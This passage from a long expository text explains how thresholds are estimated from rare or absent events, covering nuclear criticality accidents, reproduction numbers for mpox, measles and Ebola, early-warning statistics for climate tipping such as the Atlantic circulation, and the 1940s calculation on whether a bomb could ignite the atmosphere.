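The licensing review had ruled out a criticality accident, according to the NRC, so the plant had no criticality alarm. The Japanese regulator had not inspected the operation since 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility nearby in 1997, it still decided that JCO needed no inspections, because the company had reported no incidents.

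### Limits, narrow vessels and double contingency

Engineers at plants normally calculate or look up the critical amount and set a limit well below it, rather than approaching criticality gradually as Fermi's group did. The 2.4 kg limit at Tokaimura allowed about 0.45 kg of uranium-235. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that, at the concentration in the tank, a sphere surrounded by water would have needed about 1.9 kg to go critical.

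A limit on mass works only if people keep to it, so plants also use vessels too narrow for the intended solution to go critical, even when full. After an accident at Oak Ridge in June 1958, the plant allowed only such vessels in areas with enriched uranium solution. It also began disconnecting pipes, because closing a valve had not been enough. In the Soviet Union, nearly all process vessels had unsafe shapes before the first accident, and by 1968 plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of them. The accident at Novosibirsk shows that someone still has to check the shape. Vessels that are safe individually can also go critical together if they stand too close.

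The *double contingency principle* requires designing a process so that an accident would take at least two unlikely, independent changes at the same time. If each of two safeguards fails in one year out of a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same year about once in a million years. At Tokaimura the safeguards were the batch limit and the narrow column, but they were not independent in practice, because the workers defeated both by collecting all the batches in one wide tank.

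In October 2020 the NCSD Education Committee reported that there had been no known criticality accident anywhere since Tokaimura, and none in the United States since 1978. It credits safety standards, better design, closer oversight and the sharing of lessons from past accidents. Those changes are good reasons to expect fewer accidents, but the 21 years without one add only limited evidence. McLaughlin and colleagues put the rate since the mid-1960s at about one every ten years, and at that rate there is about a 12 per cent chance of a 21-year gap occurring by luck. The Novosibirsk accident also followed a gap of more than 18 years, and uranium was building up in the plant's equipment for much of that time. Regular checks of what has collected in pipes and tanks, which Novosibirsk introduced afterwards, can find such a build-up before there has been an accident.

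## Estimating an infection's reproduction number from outbreaks that died out

The sizes of small outbreaks that end on their own show how close an infection is to sustaining itself. Travellers and animals keep starting small outbreaks, so researchers can study how an infection spreads even though they may not release a virus in a town to find out. Engineers can run a comparable test deliberately by putting a neutron source beside a tank and counting the neutrons that come back.

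### The epidemic threshold

In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick, two researchers in Edinburgh, showed that an epidemic can grow only where the density of people who can still catch the infection is high enough to make R greater than one. Cases then multiply until so many people have become immune that R falls below one. The epidemic then ends, and some people never catch it.

Their theory also gives z, the share of people who eventually catch the infection, if everyone starts out susceptible and mixes evenly. Over the whole epidemic, the average person has Rz contacts that could pass the infection on. If these contacts fall at random, a person escapes all of them with probability e^(−Rz). The share who escape is also 1 − z, so

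z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

| R | Share eventually infected in a full epidemic | Chance that one introduction dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |

In a city of a million people, one case leads to about ten cases in total if R is 0.9, but can lead to about 176,000 if R is 1.1.

The last column assumes that the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. An outbreak dies out only if every chain the first case starts also dies out. Calculating that probability leads to the same equation, so the last two columns add up to 100 per cent.

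### Why a few failed introductions prove little

Infections often spread much less evenly than a Poisson distribution implies. Most cases infect nobody, and a few superspreaders infect many people. Epidemiologists describe this with a dispersion parameter, which is smaller when fewer people account for most of the spread. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts it at about 0.1 for COVID-19, which suggests that roughly 10 per cent of infectious people may have caused 80 per cent of the spread.

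The next table shows this effect for an infection with R = 1.5. The last column gives the number of introductions in a row that must fail before the probability of this happening by chance falls below 5 per cent.

| Dispersion parameter | Chance that one introduction dies out | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| No superspreading (Poisson) | 42% | 4 |
| 1 (the 1/R formula given earlier) | 67% | 8 |
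| 0.36 | 81% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 43 |

In the first row, ten failed introductions would be strong evidence against an R of 1.5. In the last row, ten introductions would all fail about half the time even if R were 1.5.

### Working back from outbreak sizes

The earlier formula for the average outbreak size, m = 1/(1 − R), rearranges to R = 1 − 1/m. If 100 introductions lead to 143 cases in total, m is 1.43 and R is about 0.3. Superspreading does not change this estimate but makes it less certain, because one or two large outbreaks can shift the average a lot.

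The formula assumes that R is below one. At R = 1.5 with Poisson spread, the outbreaks that die out average only 2.7 cases, and an analyst who had seen only those would estimate R as 0.63. The analyst therefore also needs data on enough introductions that a large outbreak would probably have happened by now if R were above one.

*Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) applied the method to monkeypox, now called mpox, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Between 1980 and 1984, investigators there recorded 125 clusters of people who had caught the virus from animals or from each other. The cluster sizes gave an R of 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42, and a dispersion parameter of 0.36. Tracing who had infected whom, which takes far more work, gave the same R and interval.

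Reported monkeypox had increased 20-fold since the late 1970s. Chain sizes can show whether people were catching the virus more often from animals or from each other, which the total number of cases cannot. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith calculated that if R had not changed, the largest of 100 chains would have a 95 per cent chance of staying below 17 cases and a 99.9 per cent chance of staying below 31. A chain of 17 would therefore deserve investigation, and one of 31 would almost certainly mean that R had risen. Ignoring superspreading would have lowered those limits to 10 and 16, and health workers would have investigated more false alarms.

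Poor records can bias the estimate in either direction. If health workers miss cases at random, chains look shorter and R comes out too low. If they search thoroughly around every case they notice, they find nearly all of the large chains but miss many single cases, and R comes out too high. R also comes out too high if two people each catch the virus from an animal and health workers record them as one chain. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith's simulations suggest that the estimates remain fairly accurate if at least 80 per cent of cases are detected.

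### Why the monkeypox estimate did not transfer

In May 2022 several countries began reporting mpox in people who had not travelled to Africa. Within a year there were more than 87,000 cases (*Modeling the 2022 mpox outbreak with a mechanistic network model*), too many for an infection with an R of 0.3 to have caused.

Immunity to mpox had fallen because countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox once it was eradicated, and the smallpox vaccine also protects against mpox. *Modelling human-to-human transmission of monkeypox* (Grant, Nguyen and Breban, 2020) had warned that the virus's epidemic potential would keep growing for this reason. *Reemergence of Human Monkeypox and Declining Population Immunity* (Nguyen, Ajisegiri and colleagues, 2021) estimates that by 2016 only 2.6 per cent of Nigerians were immune.

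The virus was also different. *Genomics reveals zoonotic and sustained human mpox spread in West Africa* traces the global outbreak to the West African branch, whereas the Congolese chains probably came from the branch historically found in Central Africa. The West African virus had been passing between people for years. *Distinct monkeypox virus lineages co-circulating in humans before 2022* describes 18 viral genomes from Nigerian patients in 2019 and 2020, which belong to several lineages and carry a growing number of mutations of a type caused by human enzymes. Sequencing could thus detect sustained spread while the outbreak record outside Africa still showed little sign of it.

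The contact network may have mattered most. Suppose that over the weeks when a case is infectious, 90 people in a group of 100 have one partner each and 10 people have 20 each. The average is 2.9 partners. If the virus passes to a tenth of partners, about the rate earlier studies found among unvaccinated household members, a person infected at random infects 0.29 others on average. But someone with 20 partners is 20 times as likely to catch the virus as someone with one. The average person who catches it from a partner therefore has about 13 other partners, so R within the network is about 1.3.

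In *Heavy-tailed sexual contact networks and monkeypox epidemiology in the global outbreak, 2022*, Endo, Murayama and colleagues (2022) did this calculation with British survey data. Among men who have sex with men, R was above one for almost every transmission rate they tried. In the heterosexual network, R stayed below one unless nearly every partner caught the virus.

Endo and colleagues' model also explains why up to about 100 earlier imported cases outside Africa had led to only three known infections. They put sexually active men who have sex with men at 2 per cent of the general population. If the imported cases were a random sample of that population, only about two of them were in the network where the virus could spread. By the table above, 100 failures should rule out an R of 1.5 even with extreme superspreading, but here they were good evidence only about the general population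 and little evidence about that network.

New York's epidemic supports this account. *Transmission dynamics of the 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City* estimates that R fell below one there when only about 1 to 2 per cent of men who have sex with men had caught the virus. In an evenly mixing population, the final-size equation predicts that 41 per cent would be infected even with an R of 1.29, one estimate for the worldwide outbreak up to July 2022. R's early fall makes sense if the virus quickly infected the few men with the most partners, leaving hardly any of them to infect, though changes in men's behaviour may also have helped. Many introductions also failed. An earlier version of the study, *Genomic epidemiology reveals 2022 mpox epidemic in New York City*, found at least 200 introductions into the city, of which 84 led to further spread.

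The estimate of 0.30 may well have been right for Congolese villages in the early 1980s. But R depends on both the virus and the population, so an estimate has to come from the population in which the virus might spread next.

### Measles in Britain after 1998

After a discredited 1998 paper linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. In *Measles Outbreaks in a Population with Declining Vaccine Uptake*, Jansen, Stollenwerk and colleagues used the sizes of outbreaks in England and Wales to see whether measles was moving closer to the threshold.

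They left out isolated cases because the records covered those badly. This raises the average outbreak size, m, so they used R = 1 − 2/m instead of 1 − 1/m. The 2 is exact when the dispersion parameter is 1. R came out at 0.47 for 1995 to 1998 (90 per cent interval 0.36 to 0.55) and 0.82 for 1999 to 2002 (0.71 to 0.87). The ordinary formula would have given 0.74 and 0.91 for the same outbreaks, which would have made measles look closer to the threshold but hidden much of the rise between the two periods.

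The rise is surprisingly large. R is roughly proportional to the share of people who are not immune, so to explain the rise alone, that share would have had to grow by about three quarters in four years. Each year's births make up little more than 1 per cent of the population, so even a ten-point drop in uptake over four years would leave only about another half a per cent of the population unprotected. Young children mix mostly with each other, and unvaccinated children often live near each other, which would make the effect on R larger. Jansen and colleagues suggest that earlier changes to the vaccination programme may also have contributed. Whatever the causes, outbreak sizes showed a danger that national coverage figures would have understated.

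Their 2003 paper warned that measles might become endemic again, meaning it would keep circulating without new imports. According to *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks*, measles was endemic in England again by 2006, and cases peaked in 2012. Catch-up vaccination helped stop the spread, and the United Kingdom gained elimination status in 2017 but had lost it by 2019.

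### North America loses its elimination status

The R of an infection in a population with no immunity is called R0. If a share p of people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, R = R0 × (1 − p), which falls below one when p is above 1 − 1/R0. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, give measles an R0 of 10 to 20, so the threshold for p is between 90 and 95 per cent, or about 93 per cent at an R0 of 15.

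| Share immune, R0 = 15 | R | Average outbreak from one import |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.60 | 2.5 cases |
| 95% | 0.75 | 4 cases |
| 94% | 0.90 | 10 cases |
| 93% | 1.05 | no limit |
| 92% | 1.20 | no limit |

MMR coverage among American kindergarteners fell from 95 per cent in the 2019–2020 school year to 92 per cent in 2025–2026, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026). Immunity in the whole population changes more slowly because each year's kindergarteners are only a small part of it.

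Kiang, Bubar and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US*, simulated 25 years of imported infections in the US. At recent vaccination rates, measles became endemic again in 83 per cent of simulations, after an average of 20.9 years, and caused about 851,000 cases. There were 5,800 cases when vaccination was 5 per cent higher and 11.1 million when it was 10 per cent lower.

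The official status changed much sooner than that. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdraws a country's elimination status when the same measles lineage has circulated there for at least 12 months. Canada met that condition first, and PAHO (2025) announced in November 2025 that Canada had lost its status, and the Americas as a whole with it. PAHO (2026) counted 5,436 cases in Canada during 2025, 6,428 in Mexico and 2,242 in the United States. The United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their status on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). By then the United States had recorded 5,412 cases that year, compared with fewer than 300 in all of 2024.

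This does not show that the simulation was wrong, because it used a stricter test. Scientific American's *See the Dramatic Consequences of Vaccination Rates Teetering on a ‘Knife’s Edge’* explains that Kiang and colleagues counted measles as endemic only if each case infected at least one other on average for 12 months. A single lineage can last that long even with R below one. Measles takes about two weeks to pass from one case to the next, so a year is about 26 generations. At R = 0.9 and a dispersion parameter of 1, one introduction has about a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting a year, but among 100 introductions there is an even chance that at least one will.

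A national R would also average over large local differences. Kumar and Lo note that fewer than 1 per cent of American counties had 20 or more cases in 2025. R was probably well above one in some communities with few vaccinated children and below one in most of the country. PAHO's director said in 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) that Canada has since interrupted the transmission that led it to lose its elimination status.

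### Was Ebola a crossed threshold?

From the discovery of Ebola in 1976 to the end of 2013, the largest outbreak had 425 cases, in Uganda in 2000 and 2001. The epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 passed 28,000 cases. This jump in size does not by itself show that the virus had crossed a threshold or that the earlier outbreaks gave no warning.

But R had been above one in earlier outbreaks. In 2004 the epidemiologist Gerardo Chowell and colleagues estimated that, before control measures began, R was 1.83 in the 1995 outbreak around Kikwit, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, and 1.34 in an outbreak in Uganda. In an evenly mixing population, an uncontrolled infection with an R of 1.83 would eventually infect about 74 per cent of people. The Kikwit outbreak ended after 315 cases because health workers isolated patients and made burials safer, and people changed how they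 cared for the sick. The World Health Organization's early estimates of R for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014 ranged from about 1.7 to 2.0, so the virus was spreading about as readily as it had in Kikwit.

The main difference was how long Ebola spread before the response caught up. The virus takes about 15 days to pass from one case to the next, so at an R of 1.8, an outbreak grows from 425 cases to 28,000 in about three and a half months. Health authorities did not identify the virus in Guinea until March 2014, about three months after the first case, and by the summer it had reached crowded capital cities. When a traveller carried it to Lagos that July, Nigerian health workers traced the contacts and stopped the outbreak at 20 cases.

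The West African epidemic therefore occurred because the response failed to contain an infection whose R was already above one. The sizes of earlier outbreaks were a poor guide to R because control measures had ended those outbreaks. The Kikwit outbreak had 315 cases, for which the formula R = 1 − 1/m gives 0.997, but R there started at 1.83 before control measures pushed it below one.

The response may also have had a threshold. A team that can follow 500 contacts may hold R below one while cases are few, but lose control once there are 5,000 contacts to follow. Governments could not have found this threshold from the sizes of past outbreaks, but they could have estimated it beforehand by counting contact tracers and isolation beds.

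## Reading early-warning statistics in climate and ecosystems

As a system nears a bifurcation, it should take longer to recover from disturbances, an effect mathematicians call *critical slowing down*. Researchers cannot disturb the Atlantic Ocean by a measured amount and time its recovery, but weather constantly disturbs oceans, forests and lakes, so they look for this effect in the size and persistence of these systems' ordinary fluctuations.

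### Why slow recovery makes fluctuations grow

The valley equation from earlier, with −m in place of μ, is

dx/dt = m − x²

In the model dx/dt = m − x², the stable state is at x = √m and vanishes when m falls to zero. If a push moves x to √m + y, the displacement y changes at the rate m − (√m + y)² = −2√m·y − y². For a small push, y² is negligible, so the displacement shrinks exponentially at the rate α = 2√m.

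If random pushes also act on x, they add σ² to its variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2α times the current variance. The variance therefore levels off at σ²/(2α). After a time t, a fraction e^(−αt) of any displacement remains, and this fraction is also the correlation between readings taken t apart.

| m | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with m = 1 | Correlation between readings one time unit apart |
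|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 |

Most of the change comes late. The system has covered three quarters of the distance to the bifurcation before its variance even doubles.

### From a time series to a warning

Analysts usually work in four steps:

1. Remove the long-term trend and any seasonal cycle, leaving the fluctuations.
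2. Choose a window, such as 50 years, that slides along the record.
3. Calculate the variance and the autocorrelation (the correlation between each reading and the next) in each window.
4. Compare any rise with a null model, meaning simulated data that resemble the record but come from a system whose stability never changes.

Removing the trend, the first step in the analysis, can also remove the warning signal, because a flexible trend line follows the slow fluctuations that should grow as a threshold approaches. In simulations by Lohmann, subtracting a straight line from each window made the rise in variance look much weaker than it was.

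A shorter window blurs changes less but makes the estimates noisier. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the standard error of a variance estimated over a time T as about √(2/(αT)) times the variance. Reducing the error to 10 per cent of the variance takes 100 time units when m is 1 and 1,000 when m is 0.01, because the system recovers more slowly at the smaller m and so yields fewer independent readings in the same time.

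The null model also has to allow for changes in how people took the measurements. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) produced statistically significant warnings from noise alone. Adding more data points over time raised the variance, and averaging a growing number of series raised the autocorrelation. Real records have such faults. One ocean dataset fills empty cells with the average for 1971 to 2000, which makes variability look artificially low in the early decades, where there are the most gaps. Slowing should raise both variance and autocorrelation, whereas each artefact in the noise tests raises one and lowers the other. Analysts can check for this difference, but Rietkerk and colleagues also found a recording fault that raises both.

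### Experiments with a comparison group

The theory works under controlled conditions. Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments on lasers and neurons that confirmed the slowing. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues later tested the theory on a whole lake, gradually adding predatory fish over three years to destabilise its food web while monitoring a neighbouring lake they left alone. They reported in 2011 that warning signs had appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing.

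Early-warning statistics can give little notice of a collapse. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment* reports that variation in abundance in laboratory populations rose above that of the controls only about one generation before the collapse. The animals' behaviour changed about twice as far in advance. The researchers tried three statistical indicators, which made it more likely that one would rise by chance.

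A harder test is whether the statistics can distinguish systems that will collapse from systems that won't. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared five mite-infested honeybee colonies, which eventually collapsed, with five treated colonies that survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. For each indicator, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive shows a stronger warning than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 0.5.

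| Indicator | Score, 20-minute data | Score, daily averages |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.66 | 0.57 |

With only ten hives, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.19 in either direction, so none of these scores differs clearly from guessing. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later failed, but they also rose in healthy ones. Temperature is also an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, just as the trawlers' catch rate was an imperfect measure of the number of cod. Even in the researchers' simulations, which tracked the number of bees directly, a significant signal took about 1,600 days to emerge, and a year of data was never enough. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability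 to empirical lake data*.

### Tipping without a warning

A run of random pushes can carry a system out of a valley that is not getting any shallower. For the equation above, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the average wait before this happens as

(π/√m) × e^(8m^(3/2)/(3σ²))

With σ² at 0.3, the value estimated for the Atlantic, the wait before tipping is about 23,000 years at m = 1 and 47 years at m = 0.4. Doubling σ² cuts the wait at m = 1 to about 270 years. In *noise-induced tipping*, a run of random pushes tips the system while m stays constant. The recovery rate then has no trend, so the run cannot be foreseen from these statistics. Someone who knew the depth of the valley and the strength of the noise could still estimate the risk per century.

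*Rate-induced tipping* happens when conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up. Suppose the valley keeps its shape but moves sideways at speed v, so that dx/dt = m − (x − vt)². Let y = x − vt be the position relative to the moving valley. Then dy/dt = (m − v) − y², which is the original equation with m reduced by v. If v is greater than m, the ball has no resting place and falls behind, although the valley is still there at every instant. Whether this gives a warning depends on how v changes. If v rises slowly towards m, recovery slows as usual, at a rate of 2√(m − v). If v jumps from zero to above m, there is no warning. That may be why Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, allow that rate-induced tipping can give a warning, while Rietkerk and colleagues say that it can't. *Koopman early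 warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) found that, in a simple model of the Atlantic, the usual indicators also raised false alarms in runs that recovered.

When conditions change quickly, a system can cross a bifurcation before the warning signal appears. Lohmann moved the control parameter m from 1 to −1 in 15 time units, and the autocorrelation approached one only well after m had passed the bifurcation at zero. Greenhouse gas concentrations are now changing quickly compared with the deep ocean, so this case may be the relevant one.

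When one system tips, it can also cause another to tip. For example, a melting ice sheet might release fresh water into an ocean current, which responds faster than the ice. For centuries the ice changes slowly, and so do the conditions affecting the current. Once the ice sheet tips, those conditions change fast, and the current may cross its own threshold before the ice finishes collapsing. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, found that the warning for the faster system then lasts only about as long as the slower one takes to tip, however gradually the original pressure builds.

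Sometimes a system does recover more slowly as it nears collapse, but the slowing doesn't show in the variable being measured. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) presents fairly simple ecological models in which the usual indicators give no warning because the slow part of the recovery barely involves the measured quantity. Lohmann notes that in several climate models, the strength of the Atlantic circulation itself shows no warning signs before the circulation collapses.

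Early-warning statistics can also signal a tipping point where there is none. Rietkerk and colleagues ran a simple model of the Atlantic twice, once with a strong feedback that produces a tipping point and once with a weak feedback that produces a smooth, reversible decline. Variance, autocorrelation and a direct estimate of the recovery rate gave statistically significant warnings in both runs. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show these signals but never tip.

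### Records chosen because they ended in collapse

Dakos and colleagues reviewed 229 papers that applied early-warning indicators to real data and found that 67.8 per cent reported success and 3.4 per cent reported failure. They advise caution about the success rate because journals favour positive results and most of the studies looked back from tipping points that were already known.

Studying only systems that collapsed creates a bias, even if every calculation is right. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that was stable and could collapse only by chance. When they examined only the runs that collapsed, these tended to show warning signs, although conditions had never changed. A stable system needs several pushes in the same direction to collapse by chance, so its swings just before collapse are unusually large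 and persistent. A researcher who checks what preceded historical collapses will therefore find apparent warning signs that could not have been used to forecast them.

The prosecutor's fallacy is named after a mistake in court, in which a prosecutor treats the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. A reader of early-warning statistics makes a similar mistake by taking the share of collapses that followed a signal as the chance that a signal will be followed by a collapse. Suppose one system in twenty is about to collapse, and a signal appears in 90 per cent of those systems and 20 per cent of the others. Then only 19 per cent of the systems showing a signal are about to collapse. Experiments such as the one on the lake avoid the bias because the researchers decide which system to disturb before they know how it will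 end.

Some of the best-known historical cases come from the last ice age. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, reanalysed three records of abrupt change from the end of that period. They found robust signs of critical slowing down before the warming that ended the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that finished about 11,700 years ago, but less clear signs before the other two changes. Earlier in the ice age, Greenland warmed abruptly more than twenty times, in what climatologists call Dansgaard–Oeschger events. In 2010, Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen reported finding no slowing before these events and concluded that noise had probably triggered them. Niklas Boers later found signals before several of them in a more detailed ice core, so whether the events gave early warning remains an open question.

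Other records show flickering, in which the system briefly enters the other state and returns, so flickering is closer to an event record than slowing is. According to *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)*, the climate of eastern Africa began to flicker more than a thousand years before two wet periods ended, with extreme spells lasting 20 to 80 years. Researchers chose all of these records because they ended in an abrupt shift, so Boettiger and Hastings's objection applies to each one.

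### When might the Atlantic circulation tip?

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt helps the water sink, which draws more salty water north. Rain and melting ice dilute the salt. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives and the sinking weakens further. In many models, this feedback causes the circulation to tip.

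Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore used a "fingerprint" that goes back to 1870: the sea surface temperature south of Greenland, corrected for global warming. Its variance and autocorrelation have risen. They assumed that the circulation follows the equation above and that m has been falling in a straight line, then extrapolated to the date at which m reaches zero. Their estimate is around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. (Many press reports gave 2025 to 2095.)

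Even if the model is right, the period in which such a warning could come is short. With 50 years of data, a rise in variance becomes detectable about 60 years before the bifurcation, but noise would probably tip the system by 20 years before it. A 150-year record also contains only three 50-year windows that don't overlap.

The confidence interval also leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues, including Boers, argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times* that nobody can reliably date a tipping point this way. They doubted the assumptions behind the extrapolation, the use of temperature to represent the circulation, and the patchy early measurements. To see how much the assumptions matter, suppose the recovery rate has fallen from 2 to 1 over a century. If the equation above holds and m falls steadily, the square of the rate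 falls in a straight line, from 4 to 1, and reaches zero after another 33 years. For some other bifurcations that appear in models of the Atlantic, the rate itself falls in a straight line and reaches zero after another 100 years. Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the present rate is really 1.3, the equation gives 73 years, and if it is 0.7, it gives 14.

Later research has cast more doubt on the fingerprint. Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues tested three widely used temperature fingerprints in five climate models, where the true strength of the circulation is known (*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, 2026). In runs without human influence, most of the correlations between fingerprint and circulation were between 0 and 0.5. The researchers then trained a new fingerprint on each model. The new fingerprints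 had correlations of 0.68 to 0.89 with the models' simulated historical circulation. When applied to observed temperatures, four of the five show the circulation strengthening since the late nineteenth century, and the fifth shows a slight weakening that could be due to chance.

This weakens the case for a long decline but does not show that the circulation is safe. The five fingerprints disagree, and each is based on a model whose ocean may differ from the real one. Recovery also slows in four of the five, but none of these trends was significant when the researchers smoothed the data over 30 years. Fossil and living shells provide separate evidence. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* interprets them as showing two episodes of lost stability, but the circulation did not collapse after the first.

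Some oceanographers prefer indicators tied to the mechanism. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, very slowly increased the amount of fresh water added to the North Atlantic in a detailed climate model. After about 1,750 simulated years the circulation collapsed, falling from 10 million cubic metres a second to 2 million within a century. They tracked how much fresh water the circulation carries across latitude 34° south, which measures the strength of the salt feedback. This transport reached its minimum about 25 years (range 9 to 41) before the tipping point. They conclude from observation-based data that the real circulation is heading towards tipping, but give no date. The method failed when they tried to predict the minimum from only the first 100 years of their chosen stretch of the simulation. The model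 also starts with this transport in the opposite direction to that observed.

Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, propose a more visible sign. In a high-resolution ocean model, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward drift since 1993 but no such jump. Both indicators come from simulated collapses, so they could fail if the real ocean tips differently.

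Climate models differ on whether the circulation will collapse. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that none of the latest generation of models assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century, although the panel lowered its confidence in that finding. According to Lohmann, the circulation does collapse within two centuries in some models. Others include stabilising processes that simple models leave out.

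### How much warning to expect

A system that approaches a bifurcation slowly takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, and experimenters have detected this change before the system entered a new regime. A system tipped by noise or a sudden change in conditions may shift without observable warning. The evidence can't yet show which kind of shift the Atlantic overturning circulation would undergo. Even if it is approaching a bifurcation slowly, detecting this may take far more data than anyone has. In the climate model examined in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014), the statistics gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

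The lack of a collapse since measurements began in 2004 provides almost no reassurance, and flat early-warning statistics would add only a little. If a signal appears in 60 per cent of systems nearing a threshold and 40 per cent of other systems, someone who starts at even odds should put the chance that a system is nearing a threshold at 60 per cent after seeing a signal and 40 per cent after seeing none. To do better, researchers need to know which variable slows down before a system tips, and how often it slows down in systems that never tip.

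## Finding a threshold from theory when no event has occurred

Nobody has watched the Atlantic circulation collapse, so forecasts of a collapse depend partly on theories about how salt and heat move water. For some hazards, theory is all we have, because no event has happened and nobody can safely approach the threshold to take measurements. Physicists used theory to foresee the nuclear chain reaction and to rule out the possibility that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But the designers of a hydrogen bomb misjudged its power when they relied on theory, and chemists' theories about the ozone layer were incomplete.

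### The chain reaction before fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it released enough new neutrons when a neutron split it. Nobody knew of such an element, and Szilard wrongly suspected beryllium. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and within months physicists in Paris and New York estimated that each fission released two or more neutrons.

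Szilard identified the quantity that mattered, the reproduction number, and its critical value, one, nine years before anyone made a nuclear chain reaction. The theory did not specify which material to use or how much of it was needed. Physicists had to determine both by experiment, and they were still taking measurements as they built the Chicago pile in 1942.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from fusion might then make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer consulted Arthur Compton, an expert on how hot matter loses energy as radiation. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*,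 Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed experiments to be sure, since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945 without those measurements. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report the following year. It relies on the fact that a fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than the heat escapes:

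1. In very hot air, some nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion between their electric charges, and they fuse. Each fusion releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy.
2. The fragments share this energy with other nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons.
3. Electrons give off X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the hot region.
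4. If the X-rays carry away more energy than fusion supplies at every temperature, the region cools down however hot it was to begin with.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the *safety factor*. The air could sustain a fire only if this ratio fell below one. The ratio shrinks as the temperature rises. Wiescher quotes their lowest figure in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* as about 1.6, at just over 10 MeV. At that temperature, fusion would replace about 62 per cent of the energy the air was losing.

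The safety margin is larger than a factor of 1.6, because that factor applies at 10 MeV, which corresponds to a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. The bomb would also have to heat enough air to stop the fusion fragments from escaping, which the report took to be a sphere with a radius of about 57 metres. Heating only the nuclei in that much air to 10 MeV would take more than 20,000 megatons, over 400 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

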